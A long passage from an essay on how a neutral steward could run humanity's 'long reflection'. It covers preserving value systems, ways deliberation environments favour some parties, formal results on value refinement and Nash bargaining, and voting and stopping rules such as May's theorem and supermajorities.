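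In the long reflection, this would mean keeping value systems intelligible even when few people hold them. The steward could maintain archives, preserve languages, and pay for the teaching of religious and philosophical traditions. These measures matter more than usual when the period may last centuries, because a view could disappear through neglect before people decided whether it was right. They are also cheap, and they don't give any faction the power to remake the galaxy.

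Dworkin's argument still depends on a judgement about what makes a culture rich, and he favoured complexity and depth. A traditionalist may think that a simple life with few alternatives is deeper than a complicated one, and that such a life is impossible to pass on in a culture with a great many options. Kymlicka suggested that a state could reduce the role of official taste by giving citizens tax credits for the cultural projects they want to support. A steward could use the same method, but small traditions would then depend on the number and generosity of their supporters.

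### A short list of shared means

The problem with heavy industry suggests a stricter test than whether each party could use something. The steward should ask whether each party would accept having it if all its rivals had it too. Heavy industry fails this test because preservationists would not accept expansionists having it. The technology to create enormous numbers of minds also fails, because suffering-focused people would not want everyone to have it.

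Some things have a good chance of being acceptable to people with rival values. People of nearly every persuasion want enough food and basic medicine, and want to avoid mass death and conquest. Reliable records of what has happened and ways of checking whether others are keeping an agreement are also useful to people with very different values. But there are exceptions. An extreme pessimist might not care whether humanity survives, and a faction planning a surprise launch will not want inspectors.

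The list also has to stay modest. It can include enough food and inspectors who can verify a treaty, but not unlimited abundance or a world government that can impose any outcome. The more the steward builds, the more likely one party will have reason to fear how another will use it.

Whether such a list counts as neutral depends partly on who is present. According to Lehning, Larmore thinks a state has to be neutral only about what people in the society actually dispute. If all five parties accept an item, the steward can provide it for that reason, without saying whose values are right. But agreement among five parties is weaker than neutrality between all possible value systems, and a sixth party with different values could remove an item from the list. The goods would also help some parties more than others.

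Besides preserving options, MacAskill wants a viatopia to cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. People focused on the present may want the steward to spend its time and money on medicine instead, and traditionalists may worry that encouraging reflection encourages doubt. Protecting everyone's capacity to reflect could win fairly wide agreement, but the steward would need a different argument for encouraging people to use it.

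## Rules for deliberation and the values they favour

The setting in which people reflect, the company they are in, and the order in which they hear arguments can all affect what they end up valuing. This happens even to someone thinking alone, and it doesn't require a biased steward. So a steward who encourages everyone to reflect may not be neutral, even though the obvious argument for doing so is that reflection helps people find out what they really value, whatever that turns out to be.

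### Reflection environments and strategies

Lukas Gloor analyses the problem in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last in a series of posts defending the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people value. On this view, people can still be wrong about their "idealized values" (what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed). To make this idea precise, Gloor imagines a reflection procedure consisting of a reflection environment, which is the set of options someone has while reflecting, and a reflection strategy, which is how that person would use them.

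In the environment he likes best, you live somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that can answer questions and set up experiments in virtual reality. You could talk to simulated historical figures, or have a copy of yourself live as someone born into a different social class. The world outside is paused. When you are ready, you write down your values. A long reflection would be much cruder and involve billions of people. The steward's rules would shape the environment in which people reflect, but people would mostly choose their own strategies.

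Strategies for reflection range from conservative to open-minded. Conservative people hold some opinions as convictions and reflect only on the rest, while open-minded people try to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. Gloor thinks neither strategy is best for everyone and both extremes are unwise for most people. He also points out that choosing to be open-minded is itself a commitment to trust the procedure more than your present moral intuitions. That commitment is sensible for someone who feels unsure, but a steward who required it of everyone would be imposing it on many traditionalists who reject it.

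### What the setting could favour

Gloor lists several judgement calls that anyone designing a reflection process has to make. He doesn't discuss the steward's five parties, but we can guess which of them each choice would help.

People who reflect alone for years may become lonely or bored, which could distort their conclusions. If they reflect with others, they will want to impress them and will come to sympathise with the values of people they love. Solitude would probably be hardest on traditionalists, whose values may make little sense away from a family or a congregation. Reflecting together favours views that are already common in the group. Farm animals and people not yet born can't join the conversation, so views that give them great weight depend on someone else to speak up.

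Participants might also be able to enhance their minds to reason better or feel new kinds of emotion. Gloor asks whether you would still trust the judgement of the person you had become. The choice of enhancements can also favour some values over others. An hour of extreme pain, safely induced, would probably persuade more people of the suffering-focused view, while an hour of bliss beyond anything now possible would help expansionists who want to fill the universe with it. Banning enhancement would keep people closer to their current values, which would suit most traditionalists.

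The order in which people hear arguments can matter. Gloor refers to a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they reconcile them with everything they have considered so far. If that is right, whoever speaks first has an advantage. If the steward randomly assigned each participant one of the 120 possible orders for five opening speeches, each value system would go first for about a fifth of the participants. Individuals would still be swayed by the order they happened to get, but this wouldn't systematically help one party. Randomising can't undo what people learned before the speeches began, though, including what they learned at school.

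An adviser who tries to be neutral still has to choose words. Preservationists will object to calling a lifeless galaxy "empty" as much as expansionists will object to calling it "untouched". Gloor adds that nobody can do philosophy without some method, so any adviser must already have views about what makes an argument good. Some arguments might also persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values to get more, and feel as if they have discovered a moral truth. The steward could let each party appoint its own advisers, who would catch one another's slanted wording, but the parties with the most eloquent advisers would have an advantage.

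The absence of urgent causes is the least obvious item on the list. Gloor cites an essay by Nate Soares, who thinks people commit themselves to changing the world partly out of desperation, when they see more terrible problems than they could ever work on. In a paused world there is nobody to rescue, so people would be less likely to devote themselves to ending some present evil and more likely to see themselves as protecting plans for a future utopia. This would weaken suffering-focused and present-focused views, which people often adopt in response to suffering they have seen.

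A real long reflection might last long enough for people to abolish poverty and most disease, and after a few generations no participant would remember either. Gloor leaves open whether this loss of urgency would be good or bad. Suffering-focused people could say that comfort makes people forget how bad agony is, and expansionists could reply that people surrounded by disasters expect too many future disasters. The steward could preserve the testimony of people who had suffered, but would have to decide how much of it participants should see.

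### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls provide some evidence about tilts of this kind. In these events, a random sample of the public reads briefing material, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, collected 65 survey statements on which participants in several countries had significantly changed their views. Coders rated the values each statement expressed, and the researchers checked whether opinion had moved towards some values more than others.

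Opinion showed no overall tilt towards left or right, with a correlation of only 0.02. But it moved modestly towards cosmopolitan statements (0.21), which look at issues across national and cultural borders, and there were weaker signs of movement towards egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist ones (0.11). The effect was strongest for the 25 statements about matters of fact, at 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism.

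The sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion hadn't clearly changed. The weakest of these correlations could easily be due to chance, and an event of a day or two is a poor model of centuries of reflection. Still, Gastil and colleagues have a plausible explanation, which is that rules telling people to seek the common good and treat one another as equals may prime them to prefer collectivist and egalitarian answers. Traditionalists who value hierarchy or loyalty to their own nation could therefore lose ground under rules that other people regard as good manners.

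The judge Richard Posner suspected the whole movement for deliberative democracy of being "a power grab by the articulate class whose comparative advantage is—deliberation". The evidence doesn't show the bad faith he alleged, but a procedure can favour articulate people even if its organisers mean well.

### Does competition correct mistakes?

The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out, in a comment that Gloor discusses, that much human argument is partly a contest for status, jobs and allies. Without that contest, people might think more carefully, but they might also drift towards extreme values that could never motivate them in ordinary life.

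Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning from one another and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people towards whatever beliefs help them win. Christiano suggests that people could let trustworthy AI systems compete for them while they deliberate, then tell those systems what to do with the proceeds. Pausing competition would also protect deliberation, but it would mean halting any economic development that might give one side an advantage.

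Christiano doesn't expect decoupling to be neutral. It would hurt people who simply want something to spread from Earth throughout the universe, because they gain when competition shapes values. It would also hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising. Persuasion is hard to classify because people learn from and manipulate one another through the same conversations. And if competition moves faster than deliberation, one party may become so powerful that the others have little to bargain with by the time they are ready to agree.

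He also worries that a community with terrible habits of reasoning, which would normally lose out to competitors with more accurate beliefs, could go on being wrong indefinitely once its resources are secure. In the comments on the proposal, Dai argued that we may depend on competition much more than this. In his account, our standards of reasoning come from the European Enlightenment, and other societies adopted them largely because they were conquered, feared conquest or wanted to keep up. Perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without that pressure, and standards would drift as fashions in clothing do.

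Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. When Dai asked how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation would destroy, Christiano guessed about 20%. He attributed half of that to errors the wisest living people could avoid, and thought competition might prevent perhaps half of those errors. Dai's guess was easily more than 50%. These are only guesses, but they reflect a disagreement about how often people recover from bad ideas when nothing forces them to.

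*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* is closer to Dai's position, crediting war and commerce with keeping merely catchy ideas in check. The author adds that engineering and commerce train people to follow a chain of logic, and that moral philosophers benefit from living in a society that values this. If the economy stops growing, one person's gain is another's loss, so people will put their effort into politics and use moral arguments as weapons, with conclusions chosen in advance. A ban on lying won't prevent this, because people can avoid awkward research or rerun an analysis until it gives the result they want.

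The point about politics is persuasive if the reflection does stop growth. The author's main example is that political fashions took hold in universities more than in businesses, because a firm loses money if it cares more about its employees' opinions than their work. This is weaker, because it is an impression and because profit tests only some beliefs. A merchant who misjudges the price of sugar will soon find out, but slave traders made money for generations and could not have learned from their accounts that they were doing wrong. Competition seems much better at correcting beliefs about how the world works than beliefs about what is worth doing, though it helps moral inquiry where the second kind depends on the first.

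A steward might look for a gentler form of competition. Christiano suggests that states could compete to be good places to live, and MacAskill similarly hopes that migration will show which societies are better. The stagnation essay raises two difficulties. A society could be pleasant because it raises no children and takes in adults from a society that does, and migration would then make it look like the better of the two. And if the steward caps the population of large countries, people can't move to the places they like best, so their movements no longer show which societies are better.

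Any level of competition the steward allows will favour some groups over others. More competition favours expansionists, because settling and growing are ways of winning, while less favours people whose values require them to give up resources, such as preservationists who leave valuable minerals in the ground.

### Views that reject open inquiry

Most of the parties could win or lose as the reflection goes on, but some traditionalists lose as soon as it begins, because they think that being faithful includes not reopening a settled question. Giving their speakers equal time doesn't remove the objection, because they would still have to defend as a hypothesis something they hold as a certainty. Even winning would not fully make up for this, just as a husband who spends ten years fairly weighing whether to leave his wife has not given her what she wanted, even if he decides to stay.

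Gloor, who is not a traditionalist, takes something like this attitude seriously, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a fear of losing the argument. He thinks people have a good reason to form convictions early if they doubt they could guard against unwanted changes of opinion during the reflection and their present views feel too important to risk. A reader objected that it seems unsafe to form convictions while so confused, and that people could keep them only by blocking out arguments. Gloor replied that having a conviction means being very confident that you won't change your mind, which is compatible with occasionally changing it. Some traditionalists would accept that description, but others would say that they are forbidden to change their minds.

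The steward could reduce the harm by letting communities opt out and raise their children away from the debate. Communities that opted out would have no say in the result but would still have to live with it. Exempting them from the debate is also different from disregarding their views altogether, which would need a separate justification.

### Reflection by each view's own lights

The best reply to these traditionalists is that reflection can help them by their own standards. Someone who is certain about the basic principles may still be unsure how they apply to asteroids or digital minds, and can gain by working this out before acting. London and Mohseni (2025) formalise this idea as a theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*.

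In their model, an agent begins with a coarse list of options and a value for each. Refining an option, A, means distinguishing two versions of it that the agent had previously lumped together. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values the agent will give these versions after thinking, and let *q* be the probability that choosing A without distinguishing them would have led to the first version. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions. One, the refinement reflection principle, is that the agent's present value for A equals the value it expects to give A after thinking:

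U(A) = E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂],

where E means the average over everything the agent might discover. So the agent doesn't expect further thought to make A look better or worse overall. The other assumption is that there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

Given these assumptions, if A is the agent's best option, refining it for free raises the expected value of the best option available. Without the refinement, the agent has to accept a mixture of A's two versions, whose value is a weighted average of theirs. Refining A lets the agent tell the versions apart and choose the better one, which is never worth less than that average and is worth more whenever the versions differ in value and both weights are positive.

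Suppose some traditionalists believe they have a religious duty to found a colony, and value doing so at 50. They think there is an even chance that closer study will reveal no important differences between ways of doing it. Otherwise it will reveal that one kind of colony is worth 70 and another 30, and that without study they would have been equally likely to found either. Both possibilities average 50, so the reflection principle holds. But after studying the question, they would choose the colony worth 70 if there was one, so they can expect

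½ × 50 + ½ × 70 = 60.

Study is worth 10 points to them, and nobody has asked them to give up a single belief.

The theory also applies to bargaining. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They seem to be in direct conflict until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. To generalise this, the authors use Nash bargaining, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash for choosing an agreement between two parties. If talks fail, the parties get d₁ and d₂, which together form the disagreement point. Of all the possible agreements, the rule picks the one that maximises

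(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are now what the two parties get from the agreement.

Suppose expansionists and preservationists are dividing the outer solar system, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They treat it as one thing and split it equally, so each scores 50 out of 100 and the product of their scores is 2,500. Then they notice that it consists of ordinary rock and a few ancient, undisturbed sites. Expansionists care four times as much about the rock as about the sites, and preservationists the reverse. If the expansionists take all the rock and the preservationists keep all the sites, each scores 80 and the product rises to 6,400, the highest possible.

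This is encouraging for a steward, because the parties have gained from their differences without either converting the other. Nash's rule also avoids the need for a common scale, which is one of the problems with equal effects. If one party doubles all its scores, including its score for the disagreement point, every product doubles and the choice stays the same. But the disagreement point is a baseline, and the parties will still argue about it.

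The result is less secure than the one for a single agent. London and Mohseni conclude that both parties can expect to gain from refining their values before they bargain, but their proof relies on the claim that new possibilities never leave either party worse off under Nash's rule, which isn't true in general. Suppose the best known agreement gives each party 75, and they then discover through reflection another that gives the expansionists 100 and the preservationists 70. The product rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the rule selects the new agreement and the preservationists lose five points. Both sides gain in the simple example above, but reflection won't necessarily help each party in every negotiation.

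### Which assumptions a traditionalist would deny

A few traditionalists might deny that there is anything to discover, because they believe revelation already covers every detail. The theorem would then give them no reason to expect a gain. But most traditions have scholars who work out how old laws apply to new cases, which closely matches what the model describes. The theorem is a good argument for that kind of study, but it doesn't imply that traditionalists should join a worldwide debate about whether the old laws are right.

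One reason is the cost of reflection. London and Mohseni mostly treat this cost as small or zero, but they also prove a theorem for cases where each refinement has a fixed cost and successive refinements bring smaller gains. The agent should continue while the expected gain from the next refinement is at least as great as the cost. If the cost exceeds the expected gain from the first refinement, the agent should never start. For people who think that doubting their faith is a serious wrong in itself, the cost could be much more than 10 points, in which case the theory implies that they should refuse.

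More fundamentally, the model leaves out the change that traditionalists fear. London and Mohseni say that it covers the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", and they set aside experiences that transform what people want. Public debate can do both. Suppose the traditionalists' present way of life is worth 80 to them, careful reflection would raise this to 88, and losing their faith would be worth 0 by their present standards. If *p* is the chance that they lose it, reflection is worthwhile only if

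88 × (1 − *p*) > 80,

which means that *p* must be below one in eleven, or about 9%. In the broadcast assembly imagined earlier, more than half of the traditionalists' support disappeared in ten years.

They could also reject the refinement reflection principle for some options. People who expect debate to corrupt them may predict that they will later think more highly of abandoning their tradition, but still deny that it deserves a higher value now, because they don't trust their future judgement on that subject. Those who do leave will probably say that the reflection served them well, and they will be right by their new standards. So the promise that reflection serves each view "by its own lights" is ambiguous, because it could mean someone's standards before the reflection or after it, and these may differ.

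### Tilting towards truth and tilting towards a party

The steward could answer that those who left the tradition had found good reasons to leave. Reflection would be pointless if it gave true views no advantage over false ones. A rule tilts towards truth if it helps a view because that view is right, and would have helped a rival view had the rival been right. It tilts towards a party if it helps that party's view whether or not the view is right. For example, requiring every adviser to say "empty" instead of "untouched" creates a tilt towards a party, and randomising the order of speeches removes a different one.

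*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that groups can respond to reasons in discussion. The support people expressed for a position predicted how the group's opinion later shifted, and the link was stronger when they justified their statements well. It was not stronger when their arguments were novel, which should partly reassure traditionalists who think deliberation rewards novelty. But people can justify a false view well, and someone has to decide whether quoting scripture counts as a justification.

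The distinction is harder to apply to values. We can tell a good clock from a bad one because the time doesn't depend on the clock. If there are moral truths that don't depend on how people reflect, then some procedures are better at finding them, but the parties have no agreed way to check which. Idealizing subjectivism instead holds that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that such a self can provide an authoritative standard.

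Carlsmith asks us to imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Altruists would call it brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. If value depends on your idealized self, the person you would become under ideal conditions, you first have to know whether that person has read the book. Giving your idealized self complete information may not settle this, because the order in which you learn things could affect your conclusions, and facts alone don't determine which of two conflicting values to keep. You could use the procedure you now prefer, but you may be mistaken or undecided about that too. Choosing a procedure that you would approve of after going through it doesn't help either, because a process that brainwashed you could also leave you grateful for it. Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever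 to match their idealized selves, and at some point have to choose what to care about.

If Carlsmith is right, there is no difference between the two kinds of tilt for some questions. A steward who said that debate had led people to better values might only mean that it had led them to the values this sort of debate produces. Gloor similarly says that if small changes to the procedure would lead someone to very different values, that person's values are under-defined, and no amount of further reflection is guaranteed to reveal a single right answer.

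The distinction still works for plain errors of fact. One of Carlsmith's characters, Alfred, wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Telling Alfred the truth helps him by standards he already has. Similarly, the steward can correct false claims about how many people live in poverty or what a mission would do to a moon, even if this helps one party more than another.

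Carlsmith also allows that many different idealized selves might agree on some things. He expects that none of his own would devote their resources to eating bricks. The steward could therefore run several reflections in parallel, varying who reflects together, the order of arguments and the amount of competition, and be more confident in conclusions that recurred. Where the results differed, it would not be justified in calling any of them the truth. Even agreement wouldn't be conclusive, because a seductive idea might win over everyone who met it without being right. Traditionalists have long suspected open inquiry of something similar, so agreement among several open inquiries wouldn't reassure them. They would want at least one of the parallel reflections to take place within their tradition and under its own authorities, with the central question treated as settled.

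## Rules for ending the reflection

Even if traditionalists had their own reflection alongside the others, someone would have to decide when all of them had gone on long enough. The obvious method is a vote. Voting theory has its own exact definition of neutrality, which makes it clear whether some stopping rules are neutral. The definition is less helpful for other rules, because one of the two options, continuing, is also what happens if nobody decides.

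### May's theorem

Suppose everyone votes either to stop the reflection or to continue it. Write each vote as +1 (stop) or −1 (continue), and the result as +1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. A voting rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots, so that only the number of votes on each side matters. It has voting neutrality if swapping the names of the options in every ballot swaps them in the result:

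f(−v₁, −v₂, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

where f is the rule and v₁ to vₙ are the votes. As Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, explains, anonymity means treating the voters equally, and neutrality means treating the candidates fairly.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets anonymity, neutrality and two more conditions. One is that the rule gives a definite result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. The other is positive responsiveness, which means that if an option is winning or tied and someone switches their vote towards it, that option must win. Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title as May's paper, gives rules that break just one condition each. Counting one person's vote twice breaks only anonymity. Requiring two-thirds for one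 of the options breaks only neutrality. Requiring unanimity for either option breaks only positive responsiveness, since a tie usually remains a tie after one vote changes.

*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List 2006) notes that Ackerman appeals to the theorem in defending liberal democracy, in the same book that restricts the reasons people may give for using power. But voting neutrality concerns only how a rule turns votes into a result, not who wrote the question, what people heard before they voted, or why the steward chose the rule. If the steward adopts majority rule because polls put the expansionists at 52%, the rule has voting neutrality, but the steward has failed neutrality of aim. A steward who requires a two-thirds vote to end the reflection, purely from fear of an irreversible mistake, may be neutral in both aim and justification even though the rule lacks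 voting neutrality.

### A higher bar for stopping

A rule that requires a two-thirds vote to stop the reflection is not neutral between stopping and continuing. If 100 people vote, stopping needs at least 67 votes, so the reflection continues when 60 vote to stop and 40 to continue. If every voter then switched sides, a neutral rule would reverse the result, but under this rule the reflection would still continue. The rule favors continuing because 40 votes are enough to keep the reflection going, while even 60 are not enough to stop it.

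The steward could require a two-thirds majority for either option. That rule has voting neutrality, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, it isn't positively responsive. At 60 to 40 neither side wins, and a 61st vote changes nothing. A job can stay vacant when neither candidate gets enough votes, but when neither option does, the reflection continues, so in practice the rule still requires two-thirds only to stop it.

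Failing the test isn't always a fault. The encyclopedia mentions juries, where a presumption of innocence can justify making conviction harder than acquittal. Goodin and List similarly say that some of May's conditions may need relaxing when there is good reason to treat the options differently. According to Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, the theorem shows only that a supermajority rule privileges one option and that the privilege needs a justification. For example, people prone to overeating may sensibly make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. The essay adds that we should judge democratic procedures by their results.

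These are fair points, but they don't carry over easily to a steward. The presumption of innocence is widely acceptable because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The steward's parties don't agree about which mistake is worse. Suffering-focused people will usually say it is worse to stop too soon, and present-focused people may well say it is worse to stop too late. The steward also can't judge the rule by its results while the parties disagree about which results are good.

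Even a slight advantage for the default can become overwhelming if decisions pass through several tiers. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of models by the physicist Serge Galam, considers people who meet in groups of four. Each group chooses a representative by majority, and ties go to the side already in power. The representatives then meet in fours and do the same, and so on upwards. If a share *p* of one tier wants a change, the share in the next tier is

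p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p).

If 63% of the public supports ending the reflection, support falls to about 53%, 35%, 13%, 1% and finally 0% across five successive tiers of councils. A large majority could therefore disappear even if every council followed majority rule and left things unchanged when evenly divided.

### Even splits

Majority rule meets May's conditions only because he allowed ties. When the votes are evenly split, no rule can be anonymous, neutral and certain to pick a single winner. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives a short proof for two voters, which also works for a hundred. Suppose 50 people vote to stop and 50 to continue, and the rule picks stopping. If every voter then switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick continuing. But there are still 50 votes on each side, so anonymity requires it to pick stopping again, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction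 follows if the rule first picks continuing.

This argument is also most of the proof of May's theorem. It shows that an even split has to be a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote for either side makes that side win, and that further votes for it can't change the result, which is majority rule.

With more than two options, the difficulty depends on the number of voters. Xia reports Hervé Moulin's result that, when everyone ranks all the options, a rule with all three properties is impossible if and only if the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding 1. For example, if 33 of 99 voters rank three options A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then each option is in the same position and the ballots give no basis for choosing one. A steward could avoid this by appointing 101 delegates, because 101 is prime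 and a suitable rule therefore exists for any number of options up to 100. But all the delegates would have to vote. If one fell ill before a vote on stopping, the other 100 could split evenly.

A 50–50 lottery restores the symmetry because each option gets the same chance, and swapping their names doesn't change those chances. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys 2026) shows that a rule can break a tie between two perfectly symmetrical options only by using outside information, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order. A coin toss has the advantage that nobody knows beforehand whom it will help.

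In a vote on stopping, although each fair coin toss treats the options alike, a series of tosses almost guarantees that the reflection will end. Suppose opinion stays evenly split and the steward tosses a coin every year. If it lands on "stop", the reflection is over, but if it lands on "continue", there will be another toss next year. The chance that the reflection survives ten tosses is 1 in 1,024.

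### Choosing a settlement and choosing when to stop

The steward can more easily be neutral between final settlements, such as settling every reachable galaxy, leaving them all untouched, or dividing them. None of these happens while people are still deciding, so a rule can treat them alike. Goodin and List extend May's theorem to any number of options when each voter names just one. Only plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, meets their versions of his conditions. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) considers three or more options and adds a requirement that irrelevant alternatives don't affect the choice. Its result singles out the rule of choosing the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, where there is one.

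Both rules have voting neutrality, but they can pick different futures. Suppose 100 people rank three settlements as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Settle everything | Divide | Leave untouched |
| 35 | Leave untouched | Divide | Settle everything |
| 25 | Divide | Leave untouched | Settle everything |

Under plurality rule, the 40 who want to settle everything win. Under the head-to-head rule, division wins, because it would beat full settlement by 60 to 40 and leaving everything untouched by 65 to 35. The steward can't use voting neutrality to choose between these rules. Goodin and List defend plurality rule only for ballots on which people name a single option, and they agree that it would often be better to ask voters for more information. Since the form of the ballot could decide what happens to the galaxies, the steward should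 fix it before anyone knows which option it would favour.

Stopping and continuing are harder to treat alike, because continuing is the default and time passes in the meantime. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) models the choice between them. Votes for and against a proposal arrive over several weeks, and a planner who wants to do what the majority prefers has to choose when to stop waiting for more. The planner gains R for a correct decision and loses κ for each day of waiting. The best policy is to act once one side's lead passes a threshold, which depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left, and is zero at the deadline. Bhatt and colleagues tested a simplified version on past referendums at Polkadot, an online organisation whose members vote on how to run it and spend its money. With a 2% tolerance for error, their rule would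 have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28 and reached a different outcome from the existing system in fewer than 2% of cases.

This policy is even-handed between accepting and rejecting a proposal, because only the size of the lead matters. But it treats waiting as a loss, κ, rather than as an option voters can choose. The higher κ is relative to R, the smaller the lead the planner should accept. A steward's parties would each use a different κ. For present-focused people it could be very large. For expansionists the physical loss from a year's delay is tiny. Some preservationists would make κ negative, since waiting another year leaves the stars as they believe they should be. A steward who copied the rule exactly would therefore still have to take sides on when to stop. The model also assumes that voters' preferences are fixed, whereas the point of a long reflection is that people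 may change their minds.

### Four stopping rules

The table shows how four possible stopping rules would affect the five value systems if nobody may settle other stars until the reflection ends. "Near-consensus" means 90% of votes, and "convergence" means that people have largely stopped changing their minds.

| | Near-consensus | Simple majority | Fixed date | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
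| Expansionists | A small minority can hold them back | They can leave once they have half the votes | They know how long they must wait | They wait as long as others keep changing their minds |
| Suffering-focused people | They can block dangerous plans | One lost vote ends their protection | The dangers may remain on the day | Opinion may settle on a dangerous plan |
| Preservationists | The stars stay untouched while a tenth of voters object | One lost vote ends their protection | They depend on what happens after the date | Every new doubt prolongs the protection |
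| Traditionalists | They can block an ending they reject, but the debate goes on | The larger parties decide | They need only hold firm until the date | Their own steadiness brings the end closer |
| Present-focused people | They may all die waiting | They can join others to end a costly delay | They do well if the date is early | They can't plan for the end |

Requiring near-consensus to end the reflection favors preservationists over expansionists, although it looks fair because every party gets the same power. If each of the five parties has a fifth of the votes, any one of them can veto an ending. But a veto can only prolong the reflection, so it is very useful to preservationists and almost worthless to expansionists, who want the reflection to end sooner.

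A simple majority rule comes closest to satisfying May's conditions, but the steward would presumably hold more than one vote, and those who want to continue would have to win every time. Suppose most people usually want to continue, but each year there is a 10% chance that a scandal or a burst of enthusiasm produces a majority for stopping. The chance that the reflection ends within 22 years is then about 90%. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) lists protection from "accidental majorities" as one of two purposes of a supermajority requirement. The steward could get some of that protection without a higher threshold by requiring majorities for stopping in two votes held ten years apart. This would still favour continuing, though less than a two-thirds rule does.

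The case for a fixed date comes partly from MacAskill, who suggests in an essay for Forethought that any major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. The period could also run in "subjective" time, ending after a certain amount of computation, which might suit a reflection in which AI did much of the thinking. He finds temporary commitments most compelling where nobody yet has the wisdom to know the right decision, such as how to use space resources. He also cites a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argues that the earth belongs to the living, that every law therefore expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force and not of right.

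Jefferson's principle would reverse the default by ending the reflection unless each generation chose to renew it. If renewal needed a two-thirds majority, 40 people who wanted to stop could defeat 60 who wanted to continue. Even if each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the reflection would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 10,000 years, because it would have to be renewed every 19 years, or about 526 times.

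If a ban on leaving the solar system lapses by mistake, ships may be beyond recall before anyone can restore it, whereas a legislature can pass a lapsed tax again the following year. MacAskill proposes temporary commitments to keep options open, but an expiry date on this ban could close them. Putting the date on permissions instead would fit his purpose better. For example, a claim to an asteroid could lapse after 20 years unless the steward renewed it.

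Setting a date also doesn't settle what happens if the parties still disagree when it arrives. Feys describes a Wimbledon match in 2010 that reached 70–68 in the final set, after which the organisers introduced a short playoff at 12–12. The change fixed when regular play would stop, but the playoff is a separate contest, and the earlier games don't determine who wins it. A reflection with a deadline needs a similar way to decide the outcome, and the parties will plan for it. If open settlement follows automatically, expansionists can refuse every compromise and wait, and preservationists can do the same if the default is permanent protection.

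Intelsat's interim agreements offer a better model than an expiry date alone. At their first deadline, talks on definitive terms began, but the interim arrangement stayed in force. A steward could likewise set a date by which the parties must start negotiating a settlement, and keep the moratorium in force during the talks. That would reassure preservationists, but expansionists would again fear that the talks will never finish.

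Convergence seems the most natural rule, since it ends the reflection when reflection has stopped making a difference. Suppose the steward ends it once fewer than 1% of people have changed their value system in the past 20 years. The steward would have to track individuals, because overall totals can stay the same while thousands of people switch in each direction, and it would have to trust what they report. People who wanted the reflection to continue could pretend to have changed their values. Slightly more than 1% of people could prolong it this way, fewer than would be needed under a near-consensus rule. And because the setting shapes people's opinions, as discussed under the rules for deliberation, opinion may settle only because everyone has grown used to the same setting. Finally, opinion could settle with a fifth of humanity in each of five camps, and the steward would have to end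 the reflection without knowing what to do next.

### Would people still want to stop?

Robin Hanson's 2021 critique suggests that the stopping rule might hardly matter, because people would no longer want to use it by the time it applied. In the passages that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces, he observes that many small choices are correlated and often add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Since this happens all the time, a ban on irreversible change would have to restrict much of ordinary life, not just a few dangerous projects. He fears that if such a thorough ban lasted a long time, people would grow attached to a static world and a small group could block the end of the ban.

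These fears reinforce each other. Under the 90% rule, attachment to waiting could prevent the reflection from ending if just 11 people in 100 decided that a reflective society was the best kind and should last forever.

Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) asks why people who had managed to sustain a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubts that there is a single best future for them to discover. If he is right, the reflection would never end under a rule that requires this discovery. Ord's fallback of a compromise between the remaining views avoids this problem, but only if the rule allows people to give up on finding the best future.

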